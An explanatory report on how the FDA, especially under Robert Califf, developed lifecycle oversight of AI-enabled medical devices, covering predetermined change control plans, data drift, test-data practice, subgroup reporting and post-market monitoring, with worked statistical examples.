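# Robert Califf's FDA and the lifecycle oversight of AI-enabled medical devices

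## Why was reviewing an AI device once thought insufficient?

In the United States, software that reads mammograms or flags an abnormal heart rhythm is a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many such products before they go on sale. That review is less conclusive for an AI-enabled device, meaning a medical device with at least one software function that relies on an AI model. The manufacturer can retrain the model later, and even if the model stays the same, the patients and equipment it is used with can differ from those in the original tests. The FDA issued a final guidance on planned changes to authorized devices in December 2024, and a draft guidance on what manufacturers should document and monitor over a device's life in January 2025. A guidance states the agency's current thinking and recommendations, but does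 not bind companies as a law or rule does.

Robert Califf, a cardiologist, led the FDA from February 2016 to January 2017 and again from February 2022 to January 2025, so both documents came out in the last weeks of his second term. According to his official biography, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Robert M. Califf M.D., MACC* (2024), he had led many clinical trials, founded the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) and, between his two terms, advised Alphabet, Google's parent company, on health. The institute grew out of a computerized database of heart patients. DCRI's *A History of Innovation* dates the database to 1969 and credits it to Eugene Stead, a Duke physician. According to Duke Health's *Robert M. Califf Confirmed as Commissioner*, Stead mentored Califf and interested him in using computers to learn from patients' outcomes.

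### The three pathways and the rule on changes

A manufacturer asks the FDA for permission to sell a device by filing a marketing submission. NIH's *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023) explains that most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) pathway. The manufacturer compares its product with a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and the FDA clears the product if the two are "substantially equivalent". FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* requires the new device to have the same intended use as the predicate. The new device must also have the same technological characteristics, or else it must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the manufacturer must submit data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and typically does not inspect the manufacturer's facilities first.

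A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III, the highest-risk class, whatever its actual risk, as the FDA notes in its guidance on the De Novo pathway. Congress created De Novo classification to address this problem. It lets a manufacturer request class I or II instead, and if the FDA agrees, later products can cite the device as their predicate. If the FDA declines, the manufacturer generally has to gather more data and try again or apply for premarket approval, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. Premarket approval is the most demanding pathway, meant for the highest-risk devices, and the manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison to another device.

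After the first sale, the manufacturer of a device cleared through a 510(k) must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets this threshold, and the FDA recommends that it keep a record of its reasons. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval. With some exceptions, any change to them that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplemental application. The FDA sets out both rules in its final guidance of December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

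Even before AI, oversight of medical devices continued after they were sold. Manufacturers had to run a quality system, document smaller changes and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. But these duties mostly concern faults that somebody has noticed, and do not provide a regular check on whether a diagnostic model is still as accurate as it was when the FDA reviewed it.

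### Models that change

The rule on changes works well when significant changes are rare, but machine learning developers routinely improve their models by retraining them on new data. In its April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA expected many modifications to involve retraining or a new model architecture. Its existing software guidance would have required another review for these changes. If a company retrained its model every month and filed a new 510(k) each time, a 90-day review would leave it with two newer versions ready before the FDA had ruled on the first. The company could hold back its improvements or retrain less often, but either way patients would get an older model.

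How much this matters depends on how a model changes:

- A locked model gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and use does not alter it. Most of the AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 2019 were of this kind.
- With manual updates, people retrain the model, test the new version and decide whether to release it. Between releases the model stays locked.
- With automatic updates, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, software puts the changes into effect without a person's decision at that step. The same scan could then produce one answer in March and another in April.

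Models that update automatically are harder to regulate. The FDA noted in the discussion paper that such a model might adapt to the local patient population, or even to one physician's preferences. Two hospitals that bought the same product could therefore end up with different models, and the FDA would have reviewed neither in its current form. The agency conceded that it had not designed its traditional approach for adaptive technologies. But Scott Gottlieb, the commissioner at the time, suggested that relying on periodic changes by manufacturers instead might delay the benefits of systems that learn actively, MedTech Dive reported.

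In a September 2026 KFF podcast, *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI*, Brian Miller, a former FDA official now at Johns Hopkins University, discussed the mismatch between a device framework from 1976 and a technology that learns and changes.

### Models that stay the same

A locked model's performance can still change, because it also depends on the model's inputs. FDA warned in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that the inputs a device receives in practice can differ from the data its developers used. Data drift, a change over time in the patients, equipment or practice that supply a model's inputs, can alter the model's performance. For instance, a hospital might replace its scanners, so that the same tumor produces a slightly different image. Many models rely on correlations that may not match any plausible biological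 mechanism, which makes it hard to predict which differences will matter. Users may not notice a change in performance, because the software still produces scores in the usual format.

The rule on changes does not help here, because the manufacturer has changed nothing.

A model can become less useful when it moves to another place, even if its accuracy holds steady. For example, a hypothetical test has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of patients who have a condition, and 90% specificity, so it doesn't flag 90% of those without it. The test is used on 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where 10% have the condition, and on 1,000 patients in general practice, where 2% do.

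| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic (10%) | General practice (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | about 16% |

In general form, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition:

share of correct alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

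Doctors in the specialist clinic see one false alarm for each real case, while doctors in general practice see more than five, even though the software has the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings. A reviewer who looked only at results from the specialist clinic could judge the software's accuracy correctly and still give general practitioners a poor idea of what an alert means.

This arithmetic applies to a blood test as much as to AI, and a hospital that knows how common the condition is among its own patients can do it before buying anything. Data drift is a worse problem because the sensitivity and specificity may themselves change. To find that out, someone has to keep comparing the model's outputs with the patients' eventual diagnoses. The FDA had not settled on a method even after the draft guidance. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on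 Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the agency was still asking the public how to identify and manage performance drift, and it stressed that the request did not signal any new expectations for manufacturers.

### How the policy developed

The FDA responded to both problems with the total product lifecycle approach, which covers a device from design through review, sale, updates and use instead of relying on one review before sale. The agency now says it "has long promoted" this approach for medical devices in general. Its application to AI goes back to the 2019 discussion paper, which Gottlieb announced on April 2 of that year, according to the law firm AGG's *FDA’s Steps Toward a New Review Framework for Medical Devices*. The paper was the agency's first policy document on a possible way of regulating AI devices, according to Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed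 Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019), and it set no requirements.

Under the proposal, the FDA would still review a device before sale. Manufacturers would follow good machine learning practice, such as keeping training data separate from test data. They would also manage the risks of later changes and report on the device's performance in real use. The agency took part of the idea from its Software Precertification pilot, which assessed the company, including its "culture of quality", as well as the product.

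The FDA proposed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a manufacturer would state in advance what it planned to change and how it would test each change. The plan could cover three kinds of change. A manufacturer might improve a model's performance, for example by making it more sensitive to suspicious lesions in mammograms. It might let the model accept new inputs, such as images from another company's CT scanners. Or it might widen the intended use, say from adults to children, though a plan could not cover every new use. Software that used skin images to manage the healing of scars could not become a tool for diagnosing melanoma under its original plan, because the risk to patients would be much greater.

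The FDA was also unsure whether it had the power to do all this. It wrote that the approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully", and in a footnote it made the same point about new ways of reporting real-world performance.

The FDA went ahead with individual devices anyway. It had already considered plans for modifications in De Novo reviews of some genetic sequencing tests. On February 7, 2020, it announced the authorization of the first cardiac ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person holding the probe. The manufacturer had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for future modifications. The agency cited that case in its *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan*, issued on January 12, 2021, after hundreds of comments on the discussion paper.

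The action plan had five parts. The FDA promised a draft guidance on change plans and said it would encourage common standards for good machine learning practice. It also planned a public workshop on how labeling could make devices more transparent to users, research on bias and robustness, and work with companies piloting real-world performance monitoring. The monitoring part was the least developed. Commenters had asked what reference data a company should measure its device against, how much of the oversight each party should carry out and how much data the FDA should receive. These are basic questions, and the agency committed only to working on pilots. The FDA had hoped to publish the draft guidance on change plans in 2021 but released it in April 2023.

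By then Congress had dealt with the question of legal authority, at least for change plans. On December 29, 2022, it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code). Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or supplemental application for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A device cleared through a 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

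Section 515C does not mention AI and also covers other kinds of device. It is narrower than the lifecycle approach the FDA had outlined in 2019. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements for the changes, and notice requirements if the device does not function as intended under the plan. But the section places no general duty on manufacturers to monitor a model they do not change, so Congress gave the FDA a firm basis for handling retraining but much less for handling drift.

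Califf's part in this history is smaller than the dates of the two guidances suggest. The discussion paper, the ultrasound authorization and the action plan all came before his second term began in February 2022. During that term, Congress enacted section 515C and the FDA published the 2023 draft and the two later guidances. Four parts of the agency issued those two guidances: the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the centers for biologics and for drugs, and the Office of Combination Products, which sits within the commissioner's office. The device center's Digital Health Center of Excellence had written the action plan. The Federal Register notice for FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists a contact from each of the four offices and bears the name of P. Ritu Nalubola, the associate commissioner for policy.

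## How can a manufacturer change an authorized AI device without a new FDA review?

A manufacturer can change an authorized AI device without a new FDA review if the FDA has already authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that covers the change. Under section 515C, the FDA reviews the proposed change and the planned tests in advance. The manufacturer then runs the tests itself and decides from the results whether it may release the new version. The FDA's final guidance of December 4, 2024, describes what the agency wants to see in a PCCP.

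PCCPs are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a marketing submission. The manufacturer includes the plan in its 510(k), De Novo request or premarket approval application. To authorize the plan, the FDA must find that the device meets the usual legal standard, taking each planned change into account. If the FDA still objects to the plan, it may authorize the device alone once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Section 515C mentions only the 510(k) and premarket approval pathways. For De Novo devices, the FDA expects to include requirements for the plan in the "special controls" it sets for each new type of device.

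### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends that manufacturers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test, so a general promise to improve the model would not be enough. The description must also state how often updates will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every customer will get the same version.

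The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the company will collect new data and establish the right answer for each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard. The data should represent the patients the device is meant for. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data.
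- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining. The trigger could be a date, a certain amount of new data or an observed drift in the data.
- Performance evaluation covers the measures, the statistical tests and the results that count as a pass. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
- Update procedures cover how the company will install the new version, inform users, revise the labeling and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether there will be criteria for going back to an earlier version.

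The same method can serve several changes, so the FDA suggests a table that matches each change to its methods.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then of all the changes together. Changes that are safe separately may not be safe in combination. For example, a company might plan to make its software work with a new scanner and to retrain the model for higher sensitivity. If all the retraining images came from the old scanner, retraining could make the model worse on images from the new one.

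A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can address some of the problems that arise when the conditions around a model change, because drift can trigger retraining under the plan. The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes under a PCCP. But this helps only with devices whose manufacturers have requested a PCCP, and the FDA left its broader monitoring recommendations to the January 2025 draft guidance.

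### Which changes can a plan cover?

The types of change the FDA considers suitable are close to the three in its 2019 proposal. A manufacturer can improve performance by retraining the model on new data of the same kind, from the patients the device is already meant for. It can also add new inputs, including, within limits, a different type of data such as the patient's age. Changes to how the device is used can include adapting it to a subgroup of the original patients for whom it previously had too little data.

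Section 515C requires every planned change to stay within the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, although in 2019 the FDA thought plans might also cover some wider intended uses. The FDA says changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients, because it believes it could not judge most changes to the indications in advance. A possible exception is a change that names an additional device the product works with.

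The FDA illustrates the limits with six hypothetical devices. One is an intensive-care alarm, which the worked example below covers. The other five are:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyzes skin lesions | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a thermographic camera, or a version for patients themselves |
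| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining at certain sites for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, but tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Ultrasound software that highlights abnormalities in the shoulder | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in a subset of the children it already covers |
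| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung |
| Imaging system sold with a drug that helps to show cancer | Image processing that is 20% faster and equally accurate | Use in a new patient population, or with a different dose of the drug |

In the ultrasound case, the software has improved for patients it already covers, but the manufacturer must file a new submission before advertising the improvement because the plan did not mention it. A company therefore has to predict, possibly years ahead, which improvements it will want. It could list extra ones to be safe, but each needs its own tests and makes the plan harder to review.

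The FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates, though it recognizes that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before filing. The option was largely untried when the guidance came out, as Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. In a webinar on January 14, 2025 (FDA's *Final Guidance*, 2025), FDA officials confirmed that the guidance also applies to generative AI, but it contains no specific recommendations for that technology.

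A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, as in the ventilator example. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labeling available to users should describe the version they have. Local versions could help where a single model handles differences between sites badly, but they also give the manufacturer more versions to test and monitor, each perhaps with fewer patients.

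### How does a manufacturer decide whether a change is within the plan?

The manufacturer does not need a new marketing submission if the description of modifications specifies the change and the company carries it out using the methods in the protocol, with results that meet the protocol's criteria. It records the change and its analysis in its quality system, the procedures and records that device makers must keep.

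If the plan does not include the change, the ordinary rules determine whether the manufacturer needs to file a new submission. If the plan includes the change but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, the FDA says the change will likely need a new submission. The ventilator manufacturer in the table made a change listed in its plan but had to use a different reference standard, so it could no longer rely on the plan.

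The FDA does not check the results of each change before the new version reaches patients. The manufacturer must keep the records, and its next marketing submission should summarize the changes. The FDA intends to use that summary to understand how the device currently works and performs, not to review again whether the changes were adequate. Safety therefore depends on how well the FDA judged the tests in advance and how honestly and carefully the manufacturer carries them out.

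### A worked example: fewer false alarms in intensive care

The intensive-care device reads signals such as a patient's electrocardiogram and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes physiologically unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the reduction must be statistically significant, and the new model's sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA's example uses letters in place of actual figures.

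Suppose that the plan requires a loss of sensitivity of less than 3 percentage points. The manufacturer runs both models on records of 2,000 real episodes:

| | New model detects | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model detects | 1,740 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Original model misses | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 1,790 | 210 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 89.5%, a difference of −0.5 points. Another 2,000 episodes would give a slightly different answer, so the manufacturer also has to calculate how large the true loss could plausibly be. This depends mainly on the 110 episodes on which the two models disagree. When the difference is small, a good approximation is:

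95% interval ≈ difference ± 1.96 × √(detected only by the original + detected only by the new model) ÷ total episodes

The square root of 110 is about 10.5, so the margin of error is about 1 point and the interval runs from about −1.5 to +0.5 points. The lower end is well above −3, so the new model meets the condition. If it also produces significantly fewer false alarms and the company has followed the rest of the protocol, the company can release it without a new submission.

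If the manufacturer had only 200 episodes, in the same proportions, the original model alone would detect 6 and the new model alone would detect 5. The difference would still be −0.5 points, but the interval would be about −3.8 to +2.8. The new model may be as good as the original, but it would not meet the condition because the data could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points. About 340 episodes in these proportions would have been enough.

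The company could not keep testing until the change passed. The FDA wants the protocol to state that if a failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer will record it and not release the change. The manufacturer can test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, which would presumably rule out a sample size that the plan had set too low. Reusing the same test data is also a problem, because developers can learn which changes score well on those particular cases. The FDA asks how the company will prevent this.

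A new model can pass the test and still miss more patients. In the first case it missed 10 more of the 2,000 episodes, and a true loss of 3 points would mean 60 more. Hospital staff who hear fewer false alarms may respond better to the real ones, but the software test does not measure that. Someone has to decide how many missed episodes are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the FDA asks manufacturers to explain the clinical reasoning behind their criteria. The plan measures the margin from the original device, so losses cannot build up unnoticed over several updates.

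In the FDA's contrasting case, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to add prediction to the indications for use, because the plan covered only detection and had no methods for testing predictions.

### Labeling, predicates and departures from the plan

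The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labeling that the device has an authorized PCCP and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After making a change, the manufacturer should describe the change, the data it used and how the device now performs. It should not describe planned changes as though users already had them. The public summary of the FDA's decision should also outline the planned changes, the tests and the results required, apart from trade secrets. The agency raises some questions without settling them, such as whether users can refuse an update and whether a company will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and report any important differences.

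A manufacturer that uses another company's device with a PCCP as the predicate for its own 510(k) must compare its product with the version the FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. For example, if the FDA cleared a device with 85% sensitivity and its manufacturer later raised this to 90% under the plan, a competitor would have to compare its product with the 85% version, even if hospitals now used only the updated one. The updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, advise companies to consider this when timing their filings.

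The guidance is not binding, but a company that uses an authorized plan has to follow that plan. According to the FDA, departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", so the company could not legally sell it. The agency could seize the product or seek a court injunction. A company can skip a planned change, or file a new submission for it, without departing from the plan.

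Changing the plan itself generally requires another submission. The FDA may also refuse a plan because of poor manufacturing practice. For a device that needs premarket approval, it must refuse if the manufacturer's methods or facilities break the quality rules. For a 510(k), it can withhold clearance only when there is a substantial likelihood that breaking those rules will potentially pose a serious risk to health.

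### What changed between the 2023 draft and the 2025 version?

The final guidance of December 2024 kept most of the policy in the April 2023 draft. According to the FDA webinar, most public comments asked for clarification, including on labeling, monitoring after sale and the types of submission that could contain a plan. Some asked for more kinds of change to be eligible. The FDA made these main revisions:

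- It widened the wording from machine learning to AI in general, although most of the PCCPs it had reviewed were for machine learning devices.
- It listed the submission types that a manufacturer can use to establish or change a plan.
- It gave more detail on labeling, public summaries and automatic updates.
- It added a section on version control, so that the manufacturer and the agency know which version of the plan the FDA authorized.

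The FDA also listed additional types of change among its revisions, but FDA Law Blog's *Small Change FDA's Final Predetermined Change Control Plan PCCP Guidance Ditches ML* (2025) found little difference in the eligible changes or the required parts of a plan. The law firm King & Spalding (2024) noted that some of the procedural revisions matched a separate August 2024 draft guidance on PCCPs for all medical devices. Many in the industry had expected that broader guidance, according to AgencyIQ. Manufacturers of other devices did not have to wait for a final version, because section 515C already allows the FDA to authorize their plans.

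The FDA reissued the AI guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA's page for the new version lists no changes. Brown and Szewczyk's account matches the December text on the three parts of a plan, the four components of the protocol, the test for a change and the predicate rule. The flowchart and the six examples are also on the same pages. This suggests that the FDA did not change the policy, although small changes in wording are possible.

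In its data definitions, the FDA's copy of the December guidance lists "sex" among the characteristics that data should represent. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the same document, has "gender" instead. Innolitics warns that its transcripts may contain mistakes, so the difference is weak evidence that the guidance was edited.

### How have companies and researchers responded?

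Industry lawyers have mostly welcomed PCCPs. Brown and Szewczyk wrote that a plan "can materially shorten time-to-market" for improvements to a model. This prediction is plausible, since a company avoids a new review for each planned change. But writing the plan also takes work, and the company may never make some of the planned changes.

At the January 2025 FDA webinar, one participant asked why the final guidance did not let companies establish a plan through a Special 510(k), a shorter submission for certain changes to a manufacturer's own device. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, replied that a first plan may involve too much information for that route, but that it could suit changes to an existing plan. Others asked whether they could add a plan to a device already on sale. They can, but they will probably need a new 510(k), which reduces the immediate benefit for older products.

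A participant from an ethics review board asked whether studies under an authorized PCCP would need the FDA's separate permission for clinical investigations. The FDA's Aneesh Deoras said that this would depend on the device and the data, but that most studies would probably not pose a significant enough risk to require it. He thought a change that did need such permission would probably be too significant for a PCCP. So a company with an authorized PCCP may still have regulatory questions to settle before it can collect the data.

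Academic discussion began before the guidance. The FDA cites several articles on its 2019 proposal, including one from 2020 in which Gerke and colleagues called for "a system view" of medical AI. They argued that regulators should consider both the product and how people and institutions use it. The FDA partly does this by asking whether tests on stored data are enough, or whether the manufacturer also needs to test how users interact with the changed device. However, it leaves this to be decided plan by plan, and a model can meet all its numerical criteria without evidence that doctors make better decisions.

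The FDA gave no count of authorized PCCPs in either the December guidance or the webinar. It said only that interest was strong and that most of the plans it had reviewed were for machine learning devices. Researchers could count the plans from public records, because the FDA refers to each one in the device's letter of authorization. Their quality would be harder to judge because companies can withhold trade secrets from the public summaries. A count would not show how many changes companies had made under the plans or whether patients had benefited.

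Lawyers at a 2025 conference discussed the growing adoption of predetermined change control plans around the world, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025). On August 6, 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a final document on these plans, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The document applies only to changes in medical device software, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

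## What did the January 2025 draft ask manufacturers to show and to monitor?

In its draft guidance of January 7, 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers to show how they had built and tested an AI-enabled device, how well it worked for different groups of patients and what they would tell its users. It also recommended that they keep measuring performance after sale, though for most devices it did not propose to require this. Unlike the guidance on PCCPs, the draft covers every AI-enabled device that needs a marketing submission, including devices whose model will never change.

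### The device, its label and its risks

A submission would begin with a description of the device, stating that it uses AI, what its inputs and outputs are, who will use it, and how much of the work it automates compared with current practice. If a hospital can adjust a setting, such as the threshold for an alert, the description should explain who may change it and how users can tell what the current setting is. The FDA wants these details because it cannot judge a device's safety without knowing how people will use it.

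The labeling gives users much of the same information. It also describes the data behind the model and the model's accuracy, results in important subgroups and known limitations. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, for example, a doctor would want to know that when the model suggests that diagnosis. Installation instructions should define even terms that look obvious. A hospital and a manufacturer may both record "sex", but one may mean sex at birth and the other the sex that patients report.

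The draft asked manufacturers to include in their risk assessment both the usual hazards and the harm that could follow if users lack information or misunderstand it. The FDA gave the risk from missing or misunderstood information special weight for AI because users often cannot check how a complex model reached its answer. The agency also said that if a device works badly in one group of patients, disclosing this may not adequately control the risk.

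### Test data

The FDA considers the model part of an AI-enabled device's "mechanism of action", so it wants to know about the data used to develop the model. Manufacturers should describe how they collected, cleaned and labeled the data for both training and testing. They should explain the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians determine the reference standard, the submission should report how much they disagree with one another.

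The draft is strictest about test data, which should not overlap with the training data because a model can score well on cases it has already learned. As in its PCCP guidance, the FDA also wants test data to be hidden from developers, to represent the intended patients and generally to come from different sites. The draft adds that a single site is generally not enough and that at least three geographically diverse U.S. sites may be appropriate. Companies that test on foreign data should explain how those patients and their care compare with those in the United States.

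Using different sites matters because, the FDA warns, a model may learn to recognize features of a particular scanner or clinic that have little to do with the disease. Suppose a hospital scans all its cancer patients on one machine and its healthy patients on another. A model could separate the two groups perfectly by recognizing the machine. It would also do perfectly on new patients from the same hospital, so the developers would have no reason to suspect a problem until they tried it elsewhere.

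Testing at new sites does not always expose such a shortcut. The draft also gives the example of a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas. If dermatologists everywhere tend to place a ruler beside suspicious lesions, test images from ten clinics could have the same flaw as the training images. The FDA acknowledges that flaws shared by training and test images are particularly hard to find.

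The draft includes a fictional submission for software that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The company develops the model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tests it on 25,000 from five health systems. Sensitivity is 87% on data held out during development and 84% in the final test. But the comparison with the predicate device uses the 87% figure, which does not fit the FDA's own advice to judge performance on independent data. The example also labels the training networks A and B and the test sites A to E, so it is unclear whether any training network is also a test site.

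The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model in enough detail that "a competent AI practitioner" could produce an equivalent one. The description should include the model's architecture, the training method, how the company chose any thresholds and what data went into any pre-trained model used as a starting point. These details help reviewers find limitations and sources of bias.

### Validation and results by subgroup

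Validation is the final test of whether the device meets its users' needs. For some devices, the main question may be how accurate the model is on its own. If a doctor makes the decision with the software's help, the FDA also wants to know how the two perform together. In medical imaging, companies typically run a reader study, which compares doctors' accuracy with and without the software.

The draft asked companies to set the study plan and the criteria for success in advance. It also asked them to report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, because good average performance can hide poor performance in one group. This is a particular concern when patients from different groups come from different hospitals, because a model may then treat a sign of the patient's background as a sign of disease.

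Subgroup results can be too imprecise to support firm conclusions. The Disease X study reports 81.6% sensitivity for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who make up 1.3% of the sample, or about 325 people. If 20% of them have the disease, as in the study overall, the estimate is based on 65 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%. The study's target was a lower limit of at least 75%. The FDA left placeholders for these intervals. It does not expect each subgroup to be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the company makes a specific claim about that group, but it asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients in each. A stricter rule would require much larger studies, but the draft's approach can leave doctors unsure how well a device works for the patients they have the least evidence about.

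Software that rejects poor-quality images can also make a model look better than it is. The FDA describes two skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs. In an illustrative group of 100 patients with the disease, the model detects 72 of the 80 with easy photographs and 8 of the 20 with hard ones. An app that accepts every photograph therefore detects 80 of the 100 patients. If the other app rejects 15 of the hard photographs and detects 2 of the remaining 5, it detects 74 of 85, or 87%, so it appears more accurate even though it found fewer patients. The FDA recommends that companies report how many cases the software rejects and recalculate the results as if the model had got all of them wrong. In this example, the second app's result would fall to 74%.

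### What does the draft say about monitoring?

Section XI of the draft covers performance after sale. The FDA included it mainly because data drift and similar changes pose risks that testing before sale may not fully control. Users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance if the process is highly automated. A decline may also be hard to notice if the device predicts a future illness, because the doctor who later sees the outcome may not be the one who used the prediction. The agency says drift does not always raise concerns about harm, so manufacturers have to assess its effect on safety and effectiveness.

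A plan could include:

- methods for detecting a change in performance and assessing its effect on safety;
- checks for possible causes, such as a different mix of patients, a change in how common the disease is, missing or duplicated data, or a change in users' behavior;
- software processes for monitoring the device where it is in use;
- a way to release updates and corrections promptly;
- procedures for telling users about the results and any corrective steps.

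The FDA says a plan should respond both to changes in performance and to conditions that may cause them. A hospital's new scanner could therefore prompt an investigation before anyone had measured a decline. But the draft sets no numerical trigger, minimum frequency for checks or deadline for acting, so each company would choose its own.

Whether a company needs a plan at all depends on the device:

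| Situation | Status of the monitoring plan |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled devices in general | Recommended as part of the quality system, but usually optional in the submission |
| The company relies on monitoring to control a risk | The FDA expects the plan in the submission |
| 510(k), where monitoring is not a special control for that type of device | Generally not required, with exceptions in certain circumstances |
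| 510(k), where monitoring is a special control | Required |
| De Novo request | The FDA may make monitoring a special control for the new type of device |
| Premarket approval | The FDA may make monitoring a condition of approval |

Existing law requires all manufacturers to maintain quality systems and report injuries. But most new AI devices that take the 510(k) route could go on sale without the FDA having seen a monitoring plan.

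In the Disease X example of monitoring, a hospital tries the software on some of its patients for a month, or provides past data instead, before using it on all of them. Software then calculates the model's performance every six months. If the result is outside the expected range, the hospital and the manufacturer receive an automatic e-mail and begin an investigation.

The example does not explain how the software would obtain the patients' true diagnoses, which are needed to detect a fall in sensitivity. Among 1,000 patients, the model gives 168 correct alerts and 136 false ones, so 55% of alerts are correct. If its sensitivity fell from 84% to 74%, it would give 148 correct alerts and the same 136 false ones, and the share of correct alerts would fall only to 52%. With about 300 alerts, chance alone could move that share by 5 or 6 points. A hospital that gave follow-up heart scans only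 to patients with alerts would probably not notice that the model was missing 20 more patients. To find out, it would also have to scan some patients without alerts.

### Cybersecurity, public summaries and the model card

The cybersecurity section adds AI-specific threats to the FDA's existing advice. An attacker might insert false data into the training set, or alter an image slightly so that the model misreads it. Attackers could also shift the inputs gradually, which might look like ordinary drift. The FDA asks manufacturers, at a minimum, to test the software with malformed inputs and to try to break into it.

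The public summary of the FDA's decision would state that the device uses AI, name the type of model and describe the data, including patients' demographics. It would also explain how the company kept the training and test data separate and how it will maintain the model. The FDA says it wants to include these details because the public has repeatedly asked for more information about how it authorizes these devices.

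One optional format for this information is a model card, a short standard summary of a model for its users. The draft's example has five parts:

- device information, such as the version, date and type of model;
- a description of the intended users, patients and purpose;
- performance and limitations, including known biases;
- risk management, including local validation, monitoring and updates;
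- development, meaning the data used to build the model.

The completed model card for Disease X states that only 10% of patients in the data were under 40, so the model's performance in that group may be uncertain. The accompanying summary gives the results in plain numbers: the software finds 168 of 200 people with the disease. The FDA says research has shown that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding, but the draft does not cite the studies.

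### How did companies and clinicians respond?

When the FDA published the draft, it specifically asked for views on monitoring plans, the model card and whether the recommended documents would be adequate for generative AI. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled medical devices* that the agency received 46 comments. Two manufacturers' associations, the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed) and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), wanted a thorough revision, and MDMA asked for a second draft with another round of comments.

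AdvaMed and MDMA mainly complained that the FDA had written the draft with complex models in mind and would impose the same paperwork on simple ones. AdvaMed objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach", Eglovitch reported. Both associations wanted the guidance to cover only deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and to leave simpler methods such as linear regression and decision trees to the FDA's existing software guidance. AdvaMed made a similar request in a later letter to the Department of Health and Human Services. MDMA also said that the sections on labeling, cybersecurity, monitoring and other subjects duplicated existing guidance.

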